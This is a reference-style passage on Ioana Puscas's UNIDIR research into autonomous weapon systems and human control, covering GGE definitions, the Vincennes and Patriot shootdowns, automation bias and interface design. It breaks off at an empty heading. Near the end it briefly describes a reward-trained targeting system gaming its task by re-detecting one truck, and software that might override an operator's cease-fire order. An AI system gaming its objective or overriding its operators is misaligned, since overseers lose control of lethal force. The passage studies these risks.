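# Ioana Puscas on autonomy in weapons systems and human control

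## What Puscas means by autonomy and human control

Ioana Puscas is a Senior Researcher on artificial intelligence and autonomy at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. She previously worked at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, according to UNIDIR's staff page *Ioana Puscas*. Autonomous weapon systems (AWS) are weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Her main work on them is a study of the screens, controls and software through which people supervise them. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) argues that this equipment gives a person control only if its design suits the user's task and the operator has had adequate training.

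### UNIDIR and the talks in Geneva

UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute within the UN that depends on voluntary funding. It advises governments, which make the decisions. Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Microsoft funded the programme that produced Puscas's report. According to a notice at the front, she alone is responsible for its views, which are not necessarily those of the UN, UNIDIR or the sponsors.

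She wrote it for diplomats working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. The treaty has 128 parties, including all the major military powers, according to the Government of the Netherlands in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), states began informal annual meetings on autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) replaced these meetings in 2017. The GGE adopts its reports by consensus, so one delegation can hold up a text. UN documents call the subject "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

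UNIDIR mostly teaches and briefs delegates in these talks. The 2026 programme published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists a preview of a UNIDIR field manual on how international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to LAWS, and four UNIDIR workshops in which delegates could work through realistic combat scenarios. Puscas presented her own report to delegates at a similar UNIDIR side event, *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

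### Automation and autonomy

Puscas defines automation and autonomy in a footnote to the introduction. Automation generally refers to systems that are deterministic and predictable, meaning that the same input yields the same output. Autonomy involves less predictable and less deterministic behaviour, to a degree that depends on the level of autonomy. She also distinguishes the two by the amount of human control and the system's ability to operate without human interference.

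Most of the available research concerns automation rather than autonomy, because automation is a much older field, and Puscas's report relies on it heavily. She justifies this by arguing that the person at the controls often cannot tell whether a machine is automated or autonomous and may face much the same difficulties with either.

Puscas gives the example of a weapon system that uses machine learning to detect a target and define its type, then presents the result to an operator, who decides whether to engage. For instance, software on a drone camera might draw a box around a vehicle and label it a rocket launcher. The software has learned from examples, and nobody can be sure in advance how it will label a vehicle half hidden under a tree. By the first criterion, the recognition step therefore has some autonomy. But the weapon doesn't fire until the operator acts, so Puscas says the system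 as a whole is "not autonomous per se", though it contains functions with varying degrees of autonomy.

UN officials make a similar distinction. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes AI as having "an assistance role" when the software draws a human operator's attention to notable objects but cannot respond to them itself.

However, Conn (2025) points out in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that a decision-support system may fall outside the category of autonomous weapons because humans remain in charge, and still lead to many more civilian deaths. Puscas's example shows who formally makes the decision, but the quality of that decision depends on the operator's time, information and training.

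### How the GGE characterizes these weapons

The GGE worked for more than two years on a "rolling text", an evolving draft of elements for a possible international instrument. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens by characterizing LAWS as "functionally integrated" combinations of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person sets the parameters of the target beforehand.

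The GGE revised that wording in paragraph 25 of its final report, adopted on 4 September 2026. The legal scholar Aurel Sari analyses the new formula in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The components now need only be "operating together", and the combination must be "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target in a way that causes loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system.

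Just before adoption, the Chair stated for the record how the Group understood the paragraph. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, he said that the test is what a system can do, not what it was designed for or its primary function. The Group had considered but not adopted proposals framed in those terms. He also said that a system still falls within the characterization if a person names a category of targets in advance and the machine picks the individual objects within it. He distinguished this from a case where the attackers themselves determine a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation.

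Neither version covers Puscas's drone camera as long as only a person can fire. But because of the word "capable", a literal reading would cover the same equipment if it had a setting that skips the operator's approval, even when the crew leaves that setting off. Sari raises a related worry about networks in which one sensor finds a candidate target, another node validates it and a third attacks, with roles that change with the circumstances. He argues that under the September wording, it may not be possible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. The Chair held that "operating together" means the same as the older phrase and avoids terms that delegations might interpret differently.

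### A deterministic gun as a test

The following test case is this reference's own, and neither Puscas nor the GGE works through it. An air-defence gun has a radar and an automatic mode that follows a fixed rule. In this mode, it fires at any object that approaches above a certain speed, on a course that would hit the site, without a friendly identification signal. The gun does not learn, and identical radar tracks always produce identical behaviour. Once an officer switches the mode on, the gun selects what to shoot and when.

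The gun is automated by Puscas's first criterion, because it is fully deterministic. It is autonomous, or nearly so, by her second, because it engages targets without human interference. The drone camera is autonomous by the first criterion, because its software is unpredictable, but not by the second, because a person makes the decision. Puscas does not say in her footnote which criterion prevails when they conflict.

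The GGE's answer is clearer. The gun identifies, selects and engages targets without an operator, so the December 2025 text covers it, although that text left room to exclude certain types of system later. The September 2026 wording also covers it if an engagement by the gun could kill someone. A gun that can bring down a crewed aircraft meets that condition, even if it was built to stop missiles. Neither version uses predictability as a criterion. At the final session, Nigeria, an observer state, praised the paragraph as functional and technologically neutral, according to another United Nations transcript. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had called the draft paragraph a "workable and principled definition" that states should not narrow.

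The GGE has the better test for human control. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the core problem with AWS is that the environment triggers the weapon, and the user does not know or choose the specific target, time or place. This is true of the gun, because the officer may know the firing rule and still not know that a damaged airliner without a working transponder is about to satisfy it.

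Determinism does make the officer's job easier. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) describes systems that are located close to their users and have fixed, simple target profiles, such as projectiles in the sky. Their operators are more likely to understand what might trigger the weapon and can adapt it or shut it off. Puscas's first criterion is therefore more useful for judging how hard a weapon will be to control than for deciding whether the rules should cover it.

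### Three forms of control

Puscas draws on a report by Boulanin and colleagues to explain what human control consists of. The report, a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is based on a two-day expert workshop in Stockholm in June 2019 and on further research, so its scheme rests more on legal, ethical and military reasoning than on trials of weapons. Puscas summarises its three practical measures as control of the weapon's parameters, control of the environment of use, and control through human–machine interaction during use.

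Suppose, as an illustration, that the same gun protects a military airfield from rockets for one night:

- **Weapon parameters.** The crew sets the gun to fire only at objects with the speed and trajectory of a rocket. They block the arc that points towards the nearby town, limit the number of rounds, and have automatic mode end at dawn.
- **Environment.** The commander closes the airspace to civilian flights and clears people from the ground where shells and debris may land.
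- **Interaction during use.** An operator beside the gun watches the radar tracks and can stop the firing.

If a medical helicopter strays into the closed airspace, the environmental control has failed, but the speed setting should still keep the gun from firing. If a radar error makes the helicopter look faster than it is, the operator has a chance to intervene. That chance may be slim when a rocket is seconds from impact, so protection then depends mostly on the settings chosen hours earlier. Puscas reprints a GGE Chair's summary from the 2020 session, which says there might always be a point after which a person can no longer intervene.

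The three types of control overlap a little. Puscas's example of environmental control is a limit on location, whereas Boulanin and colleagues class spatial limits as controls on the weapon's parameters and reserve environmental control for measures such as keeping civilians away. More importantly, Boulanin and colleagues call for combining the three types under a legal standard that requires the user to have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in an attack and be able to limit them as IHL requires.

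Puscas focuses on the third form. The human–machine interface is the hardware and software through which an operator receives information and gives commands. It allows a person to step in when the other controls falter or the situation changes. She says explicitly that control does not depend solely on interfaces or on the ability to take over manually.

### "Human control" and "meaningful human control"

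Many campaigners and some governments prefer the narrower phrase "meaningful human control", which the organisation Article 36 introduced. Puscas explains that it refers specifically to human control over critical decisions in the use of lethal force. She considers the term very influential and more precise than talk of human "judgment" or of a person "in the loop". But she says she uses the broader "human control" because it is more common in technical literature. She adds that the narrower term left theoretical, practical and legal ambiguities unresolved, including what legal rules would follow from it.

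Boulanin and colleagues also chose "human control". Their reasons, which are not Puscas's, were that the phrase had wide support in the GGE, that it avoided definitions that new technology would soon outdate, and that it kept attention on the central concern, the loss of control over the use of force.

The case for the narrower term, "meaningful human control", is that it commits a speaker to the view that having some control is not always enough, whereas "human control" sets no minimum. A person who presses a button every few seconds, without understanding what the machine has found, exercises some control over it. Governments can also endorse "human control" while committing themselves to almost nothing. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control an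 important element of compliance with IHL. In the same statement, it said that states should decide the forms and methods for themselves and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

Still, the adjective leaves the threshold undefined. Boulanin and colleagues define it more exactly, without the adjective, as reasonable certainty about effects and the ability to limit them. Puscas's broad term is a sensible choice for a study of how operators and machines work together, but a legal rule would also need a standard like theirs.

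Puscas reports a deeper objection from a 2021 work by Schwarz. Schwarz argues that talking about "control" is misleading when machines increasingly take on decision-making roles, because it implies that they are tools over which their users keep full agency. Puscas acknowledges the problem but continues to use the term.

### Full autonomy, and the weapons now in use

In 2022 Puscas wrote that full autonomy in weapon systems was "neither feasible at the moment, nor desirable from a military efficiency standpoint". Her footnote cites two GGE documents from 2018, which were already four years old, and AI has progressed quickly since then. By "full autonomy" she seems to mean a machine entirely independent of human control or supervision, which is more extreme than an AWS, and she says no system to date had been fully autonomous in this sense. The air-defence gun meets the GGE's characterization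 of an AWS even though an officer decides when to switch it on, so the use of AWS in war would not by itself prove her wrong.

Several sources say that such use has begun. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in September that countries were already developing and using weapons that can select targets and apply force to them without human involvement. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) cited "growing reports" of battlefield deployment that month but did not name a weapon or an incident. In November, after the CCW's Review Conference failed to launch treaty negotiations, Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said that "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle" was in use on the battlefield (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal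 rules on AI weapons*, 2026). Her phrase is broad enough to include decision-support software of the kind that SIPRI says Israel has reportedly used in Gaza, which the GGE's rolling text at the time did not cover.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives a more cautious account. In March it described LAWS as "not yet in widespread development" and noted that US policy does not prohibit them. Both accounts can be true, since a few armies may field a weapon long before most are developing one. They are also hard to check from outside, because a drone strike looks the same on video whether an operator approved the target or the software chose it. These sources support the claim that some use has begun, but give no reliable count of the weapons or of how often they fired without a person's approval.

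## Evidence from accidents and studies of operators

Puscas argues that a person assigned to supervise an automated weapon may be unable to control it. People cannot keep their attention on a screen for hours when almost nothing happens, and they stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Confusing displays and poor training make both problems worse. She supports this with two military cases, laboratory research on automation and some early work on partly automated cars.

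### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner carrying some 290 people over the Persian Gulf. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. In Puscas's account, a poorly designed interface led the crew to mistake the airliner for a fighter jet. The display made the plane seem to be descending towards the ship when "in fact it was moving away", and the crew trusted Aegis too much to challenge the identification.

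US investigators reconstructed the flight second by second from the ship's data tapes. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) gives this sequence:

1. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away, heading towards the ship.
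2. An operator queried its transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft, and received one brief military reply. He announced an F-14 fighter. The reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had to move the equipment's search area by hand to follow the airliner.
3. The crew sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. The captain had clearance to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off.
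4. When the aircraft was less than 15 miles away, a crew member began to report that it was losing altitude. His own console would have shown it climbing.
5. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of those reports. The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, about 8 nautical miles from the ship.

The airliner was climbing, but it was also approaching at five or six miles a minute. Puscas's source for this point, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006), described it as "climbing away from the ship". Puscas repeated the mistaken claim that it was moving away and left out the correct detail that it was climbing. This matters because an unidentified aircraft really was approaching the captain's ship, and the crew's errors concerned its identity and altitude.

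The investigation partly supports her criticism of the displays. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. Cummings adds that the display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so controllers had to compare readings and work out the rate themselves. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking at ways to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending on the large screens.

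But a quick look at a console would have exposed the false reports. Navy medical experts attributed them to stress, fatigue and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject information that does not fit. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor who checked the flight schedule also missed the airliner, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the two airports were in different time zones.

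There is less support for the claim that the crew trusted Aegis too much. The system's sensor data were accurate, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. A person made the wrong identification. The officer advising the captain on air threats testified that he had reacted to reports from people he knew to be reliable. He did not check those reports against his own console, so the problem was closer to trusting colleagues too much and using the machine too little.

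The case therefore also supports the argument that automation can reduce human error. An automatic warning that the spoken reports contradicted the radar might have made the captain hesitate. It might not have changed his decision. Crowe doubted that the altitude reports were decisive, but General George Crist of US Central Command thought the last of them "may have been pivotal". These judgments call for some caution, because the US military was investigating its own conduct and Crowe placed the main blame on Iran. The flight data are more reliable, because information from a second ship corroborated the tapes.

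### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which would make it an AWS under the GGE's characterization.

Puscas refers to the shooting down of a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 by Patriot missiles as "the Patriot fratricide incident of 2003", but these were two incidents, on 22 March and 2 April, according to FlightGlobal. They happened in different ways, and the F/A-18 case supports her argument much more strongly than her summary suggests.

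The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot's operators fired, and both airmen died. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributing factors. The computer's criteria were very broad, covering missiles from around the world rather than only the known Iraqi threat. The aircraft's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery lacked the codes for another identification signal. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the operators could not see the wider air picture.

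The Patriot crew had followed their rules, and the American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US investigators found no negligence. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them little about false alarms. The British board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

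Puscas says that the operators had 10 seconds to veto the computer's decision. She takes the figure from Cummings, who credits a 2003 Army report. However, the UK Ministry of Defence says that they had "about one minute" to decide whether to engage the Tornado. A Patriot officer quoted by U.S. Air Forces Central gave a general figure of "as little as 30 seconds". Ten seconds may be right for some engagements, but not for this one. The longer time does not weaken Puscas's argument, because another minute with the same information and training might have made no difference.

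Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how the F/A-18 was lost. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and led an Army study of the shootdowns. After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so Patriot could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

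Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist, found the F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

The commanders had added a human decision to the process, but the officer who made it either did not know or did not remember what his order would do. Puscas warns about just this kind of failure. Official accounts put more emphasis on mistaken identity. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command center mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. An Army board also recommended reprimanding the officer for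 not aborting the engagement, a recommendation Hawley attributes to hindsight bias. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has an interest in this reading of events, although the warning adds to his credibility.

Displays were part of the problem in 2003, as Puscas says. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation were poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. It also blamed unreliable identification equipment and weak communication between air-defence systems. Training was another problem, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

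### How bad was Patriot's record?

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called Patriot's rate of friendly fire "unacceptable", at two of 11 engagements, or 18%. The Defense Science Board compared the losses with the amount of friendly air traffic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, which could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. By that count, Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the risk of friendly fire when Patriot fired, and the second measures the risk to a friendly flight.

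Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Slower, more manual operation might have saved the two aircraft but also might have let some of those missiles through. Hawley accepts that defence against a large salvo requires a high level of automation, because operators could not keep up. The Board still recommended more operator control, because friendly aircraft had outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

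A more recent friendly fire incident involved similar human problems, and the findings concern teamwork and pressure as much as automation. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, investigators blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that crew members did not challenge mistakes firmly enough. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that an early Houthi attack had added to the crews' stress.

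### Attention and the automation conundrum

Accident investigators study failures and do not usually count the errors that operators caught, so they can show how supervision fails but not how often. Experiments are better for measuring how often it fails, because researchers decide when the machine makes a mistake and can compare people working under different conditions.

It is well established that people are bad at watching for rare events. An American general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep Patriot crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Puscas cites a 2001 study by Metzger and Parasuraman in which even experienced air traffic controllers were worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft when they passively monitored simulated traffic than when they actively controlled it.

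The researcher Mica Endsley describes an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and take over when they need to. Puscas describes the loss of alertness as "directly proportional" to automation and reliability. That is too exact, because Endsley says only that the loss grows as they increase.

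Despite the conundrum, a more reliable machine can still be safer overall, even if its operators catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one air-defence system misidentifies 100 of every 10,000 objects and its alert operators catch 80 of those errors, leaving 20. A better system makes only 10 errors, but its complacent operators catch two, leaving eight. However, a government that approved the better system because a person would be supervising it would be relying on a check that misses four out of five errors.

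Research on the "lumberjack effect", named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, supports this picture of benefits and harms. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved performance when the system worked but worsened it when the system failed. The harm was most likely once automation moved from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. A weapon that recommends or selects targets is in this riskier category.

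### Too much trust and too little

Puscas uses the term trust calibration for the match between an operator's trust in a system and what the system can do. Trusting a system too much leads people to accept its mistakes. Cummings describes a 1999 experiment in which participants monitored gauges and performed a tracking task with automated advice. Thirty-nine out of 40 followed incorrect advice, even though there was evidence against it and they could have checked.

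That result comes from a simple laboratory task, so the figure should not be applied to missile crews. In a flight simulation that Cummings describes, people who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of this kind. Experience helps less reliably. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged.

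Operators can also trust a system too little. If they second-guess every step during a missile salvo, they may prevent the system from responding in time. The right level of trust therefore depends on the situation. Patriot deserved considerable trust against ballistic missiles over Iraq and much less when it had to distinguish a missile from a friendly aircraft. A crew that knew only Patriot's overall success rate could not have known when to trust it less.

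Experiments also have limits as evidence about weapons. Participants do not fear for their lives, and researchers have only a few hours with each person, so they usually have to make the machine fail much more often than a working weapon would. Frequent failures could keep participants more alert than a real crew, while real danger could make a crew either more careful or more prone to error. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

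### Lessons from partly automated cars

Puscas uses cars to show what happens when people misunderstand how much a machine is doing. She cites work published in 2017 by Flemisch and colleagues, who describe an "unsafe valley" between partial and high automation, where drivers can crash because they think the car is handling more of the driving than it is. Puscas calls the studies preliminary. Flemisch and colleagues found unsafe regions around otherwise safe designs, especially in transitions between modes, but did not conclude that automation is unsafe in itself.

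The comparison with driving is useful because the F/A-18 incident involved a similar confusion about modes. But a driver can see the road and can often reduce the danger by braking. A Patriot operator sees only what the sensors and displays show, and holding fire can be fatal if the missile is real. Weapons also face enemies who try to deceive them, which cars in ordinary traffic do not.

The car research shows that sharing control can be dangerous, but it doesn't settle whether to give the driver more to do or to build a car that never needs a driver. Hawley describes a similar "dangerous middle ground" for weapons, where the machine still needs human help but people are badly placed to give it. The case for keeping a person in control of a weapon therefore has to rest on law and ethics as well as on evidence that people make poor supervisors.

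### Training operators

Puscas says that operators need an accurate mental model of the system, including which tasks it performs, where its limits are and how it is likely to fail. Otherwise they may carry over habits from older equipment or expect too much of the new system. She quotes Hawley's conclusion that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

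The Tornado case shows that the content of training matters as well as the amount. The UK Ministry of Defence described the Patriot crew as "fully trained", but their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. Hawley recommends practice with difficult and ambiguous cases instead of rote drills, so crews learn when to trust or question the system.

Puscas notes that some people sustain vigilance better than others, but that errors increase with time spent on repetitive supervision even after careful selection and training. She therefore recommends giving operators meaningful tasks and introducing autonomous functions gradually. For example, an operator who regularly identifies aircraft is more likely to spot a wrong label than one who only waits for an alarm.

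Operators of a system that keeps learning may train on one version and then work with another that behaves differently because it has learned from a different environment. Puscas concludes that militaries need to update training as the system changes. The inference is sensible, but the Patriot and Vincennes cases are not evidence for or against it, since neither involved a weapon that learned in use.

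Patriot offers some evidence on how much improved training can help. After 2003, the Army added scenarios based on the shootdowns and taught crews to question the computer's identifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when crews faced situations they had not trained for. He also thought training was still too short and that soldiers moved on before they became proficient, so the tests do not show what a fuller programme could achieve.

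After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The rule guards against another mistaken launch, but he warned that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission.

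## Evidence from design research and expert interviews

Accidents and experiments show how operators lose control of a weapon. Puscas draws on design research and expert interviews for ideas about how a better interface might help them keep it. She interviewed eight experts in March and April 2022. Five agreed to be named (Mennatallah El-Assady, Mica Endsley, Parrish Hanna, Ming Hou and Matthew Johnson), and three are anonymous. Her report has no section on method, so readers cannot tell how she chose these people, what she asked them or how she handled disagreements.

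Interviews like these can show which problems designers run into and what they think causes them, but not how common a problem is or whether a proposed remedy works. Puscas's sources also overlap. For example, she supports her list of what an interface must provide with a 2014 paper by Johnson and colleagues and her interview with Johnson, which amounts to citing one researcher's view twice. Agreement between interviewees is stronger evidence, as when three of them told her how hard it is to train people on a system that keeps learning.

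### What an interface must provide

Johnson and colleagues list three properties. Observability means the operator can monitor the system's status, predictability means the operator understands how the system behaves, and directability means the operator can influence it.

Puscas combines this list with the idea of situation awareness, which Endsley divided into three levels in 1995. A person first perceives what is present, then understands what it means, then predicts what will happen next. A commander might see an enemy aircraft on a screen, realise that it threatens a supply route, and work out where it will attack.

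Hou described to Puscas how an exchange with an autonomous weapon might go. The operator works through a menu and enters the target's coordinates. The system responds with its own coordinates and an assessment, for instance of collateral damage. The following invented attack on a rocket launcher beside a road extends that exchange to show where it can fail:

1. **Input.** The operator swaps two digits of the coordinates. If the screen only repeats the digits, the mistake is easy to miss. A marker on a map would reveal that the drone is heading for a farm.
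2. **Output.** With the digits corrected, the system returns coordinates 60 metres from those the operator entered. The operator sees the difference but does not know whether the launcher has moved or the software has picked out another vehicle.
3. **Approach.** A bus comes down the road. The operator expects the drone to wait, because it always waited in training, but this version of the software continues unless someone cancels the attack.
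4. **Intervention.** The operator realises what is about to happen and presses the abort button. The radio link has dropped, and the command never arrives.

The first three failures correspond to the three levels of situation awareness. At the fourth step, the operator understands the situation fully but still has no control, so directability needs separate attention. A better screen would not solve every problem either, because, as Puscas notes, awareness also depends on stress, workload and sensor quality. If the camera did not capture the bus, for example, the display cannot show it.

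### "Readily understandable" interfaces

US policy requires the interfaces of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be "readily understandable to trained operators". Puscas quotes this rule from the first version of Directive 3000.09 (Department of Defense, 2012), which also called for "traceable feedback" on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The department replaced the directive in January 2023, six months after her report came out. The new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the phrase and adds, as an example, that the interface should clearly indicate which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. Feedback must now be "transparent" instead of "traceable". Another clause requires "relevant personnel" to be able to see into, audit and explain the technologies and data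 sources that a weapon uses. Paul Scharre (2023) of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, notes that this clause was new and connects it to the rise of deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain. The "relevant personnel" need not include the operator, so an engineer's ability to explain the system might be enough to satisfy the clause.

The 2023 text may no longer be in force. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline for the update fell in early September.

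Puscas worries that people will take "readily understandable" to mean simple, and that designers will then concentrate on colours and font sizes. One anonymous interviewee said that such details were "not the place to start". She also cites specialists in cognitive systems engineering, the study of how people and machines handle complex work together. Many of them think a well-designed interface merely hides a system's complexity from the user rather than making it manageable, and several of her interviewees agreed.

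Simplification does sometimes work. In studies of reconnaissance drones, operators wanted to "fly the camera", meaning they cared about where it pointed and not about steering the aircraft. Designers therefore focused on interfaces without direct control of roll, pitch and yaw, which spared the operators unnecessary work.

A simple display becomes dangerous when it omits something that the decision depends on. Before Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, the officer needed to know that a ready launcher would fire by itself in automatic mode. A single "launchers ready" light would have been easy to read but would have left that out. The example in the 2023 directive, an interface that indicates what the system is going to do, addresses this kind of failure.

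### From human-centred design to adaptive systems

Early interfaces mostly displayed what a system's engineers considered important. Human-centred design emerged in the 1980s to correct this. Designers study how operators work, build a version of the interface, let people use it and revise it. One of Puscas's interviewees called the process "evidence-based evolutionary tinkering". For more autonomous systems, Endsley recommends that the interface also show what mode the system is in and how close it is to its limits, and help the operator switch to manual control.

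Since the 2010s, researchers have paid more attention to how people and machines depend on each other during a task. Johnson and colleagues proposed one such approach, coactive design, in 2011. For example, software might search a valley for rocket launchers while an operator checks each candidate. Besides dividing the work between them, a coactive designer would ask what the operator needs from the software to check a candidate, such as a second camera angle, and how the operator can redirect a search that has missed something. Researchers call this human–AI teaming, a term that fits poorly with the GGE's principle against describing weapons in human terms.

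Co-adaptive guidance, which Sperrle and colleagues described in 2020, is meant for systems that continue to learn. El-Assady told Puscas that in such systems the operator's understanding, the facts on the ground and the AI model can all change. For instance, an enemy might start hiding launchers under farm tarpaulins, and the software might learn from new images to label covered trailers as launchers. An operator who assumes it still ignores trailers would then misunderstand what a label means.

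A co-adaptive interface would show the operator that the model had changed and, in some situations, display a message such as "I do not know" or "I need input." The software would also keep a model of the operator, and it might stop if someone else suddenly took over the controls.

These messages are useful only if the software can detect that a case is unfamiliar, so they offer no protection when it makes an error without detecting any uncertainty. Another proposal, dynamic task allocation, has a similar weakness. It gives the riskiest and most morally significant decisions to people and leaves the rest to software, so someone or something has to recognise in time which decisions should go to people.

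Hou and colleagues propose systems that use biometric and neurophysiological data to assess the operator's state and workload, and to check whether stress has affected the operator's commands. Designers would have to decide whether the software could reject a frightened operator's order to cease fire. If it could, a feature meant to support human control would take that control away. The value of these proposals in combat is still unknown. Puscas says that the military use of such data remains largely exploratory, and she cites no trial of co-adaptive guidance in a weapon.

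The same uncertainty applies to immersive interfaces, which surround the operator with a three-dimensional view of the scene. Puscas suggests that they might reduce the "moral buffer" that lets remote operators distance themselves from the consequences of their actions. But Cummings, from whom she takes the idea, warns against graphics that make an interface look like a video game, so an immersive display could instead strengthen the buffer.

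### Predictability, reliability and brittleness

A system is predictable if people can understand and anticipate its behaviour, and reliable if it consistently performs its intended function. A gun that always shoots two metres to the left is unreliable because it misses its target, but it is highly predictable, so the gunner can correct for it. A program that correctly identifies 99 of every 100 vehicles is fairly reliable, but it is unpredictable if nobody can tell which vehicle it will get wrong.

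Good test results are therefore not enough to show that an operator can anticipate a weapon's mistakes. The GGE Chair's 2020 summary treats both reliability and predictability as legally important. One of its possible elements for agreement would make it inherently unlawful to use weapons that "cannot reliably or predictably perform their functions" in line with the user's intention to comply with IHL.

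In *AI and International Security* (2023), Puscas examines the causes of unpredictable behaviour in more detail. She interviewed seven experts for this classification of AI risks, which she wrote as groundwork for confidence-building measures between states. Half of it covers the technology itself (safety failures, cyberattacks and problems in human–machine interaction), and the other half covers the effects on global security.

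One safety problem is brittleness, where a system works well within certain bounds but may fail abruptly outside them. Puscas gives the example of a program that has learned from thousands of images of ships but still fails to recognise one when the weather changes. She noted in 2023 that some AI systems, such as large language models, generalised better, but that this ability introduced other safety problems.

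Another difficulty is task specification, which means conveying to a machine-learning system exactly what it should do. Puscas imagines a system rewarded for detecting military trucks in an area. It may learn to circle a small patch and detect the same truck over and over. Developers find and fix many such failures during training, but she considers it impractical to assume that they can always prevent these failures.

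Her taxonomy also connects technical failures to the people who have to notice them. In one hypothetical scenario, a surveillance drone's navigation software fails over mountains, lakes and settlements, and the drone strays across a tense border, which the neighbouring country could take for an attack. Elsewhere she warns that operators may lack the training to recognise that a system is under cyberattack or has stopped working properly. The border scenario illustrates how harm could happen but does not show how likely that harm is.

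The 2023 report also corrects her earlier account, which described the Patriot shootdowns as one incident, but it keeps the 10-second figure. It says that a failure of the system itself was not among the causes, which is hard to reconcile with the computer's mistake about the Tornado. Task specification, a term from her taxonomy, describes the problem better, because the computer applied the overly broad criteria that people had given it.

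### How explanations work

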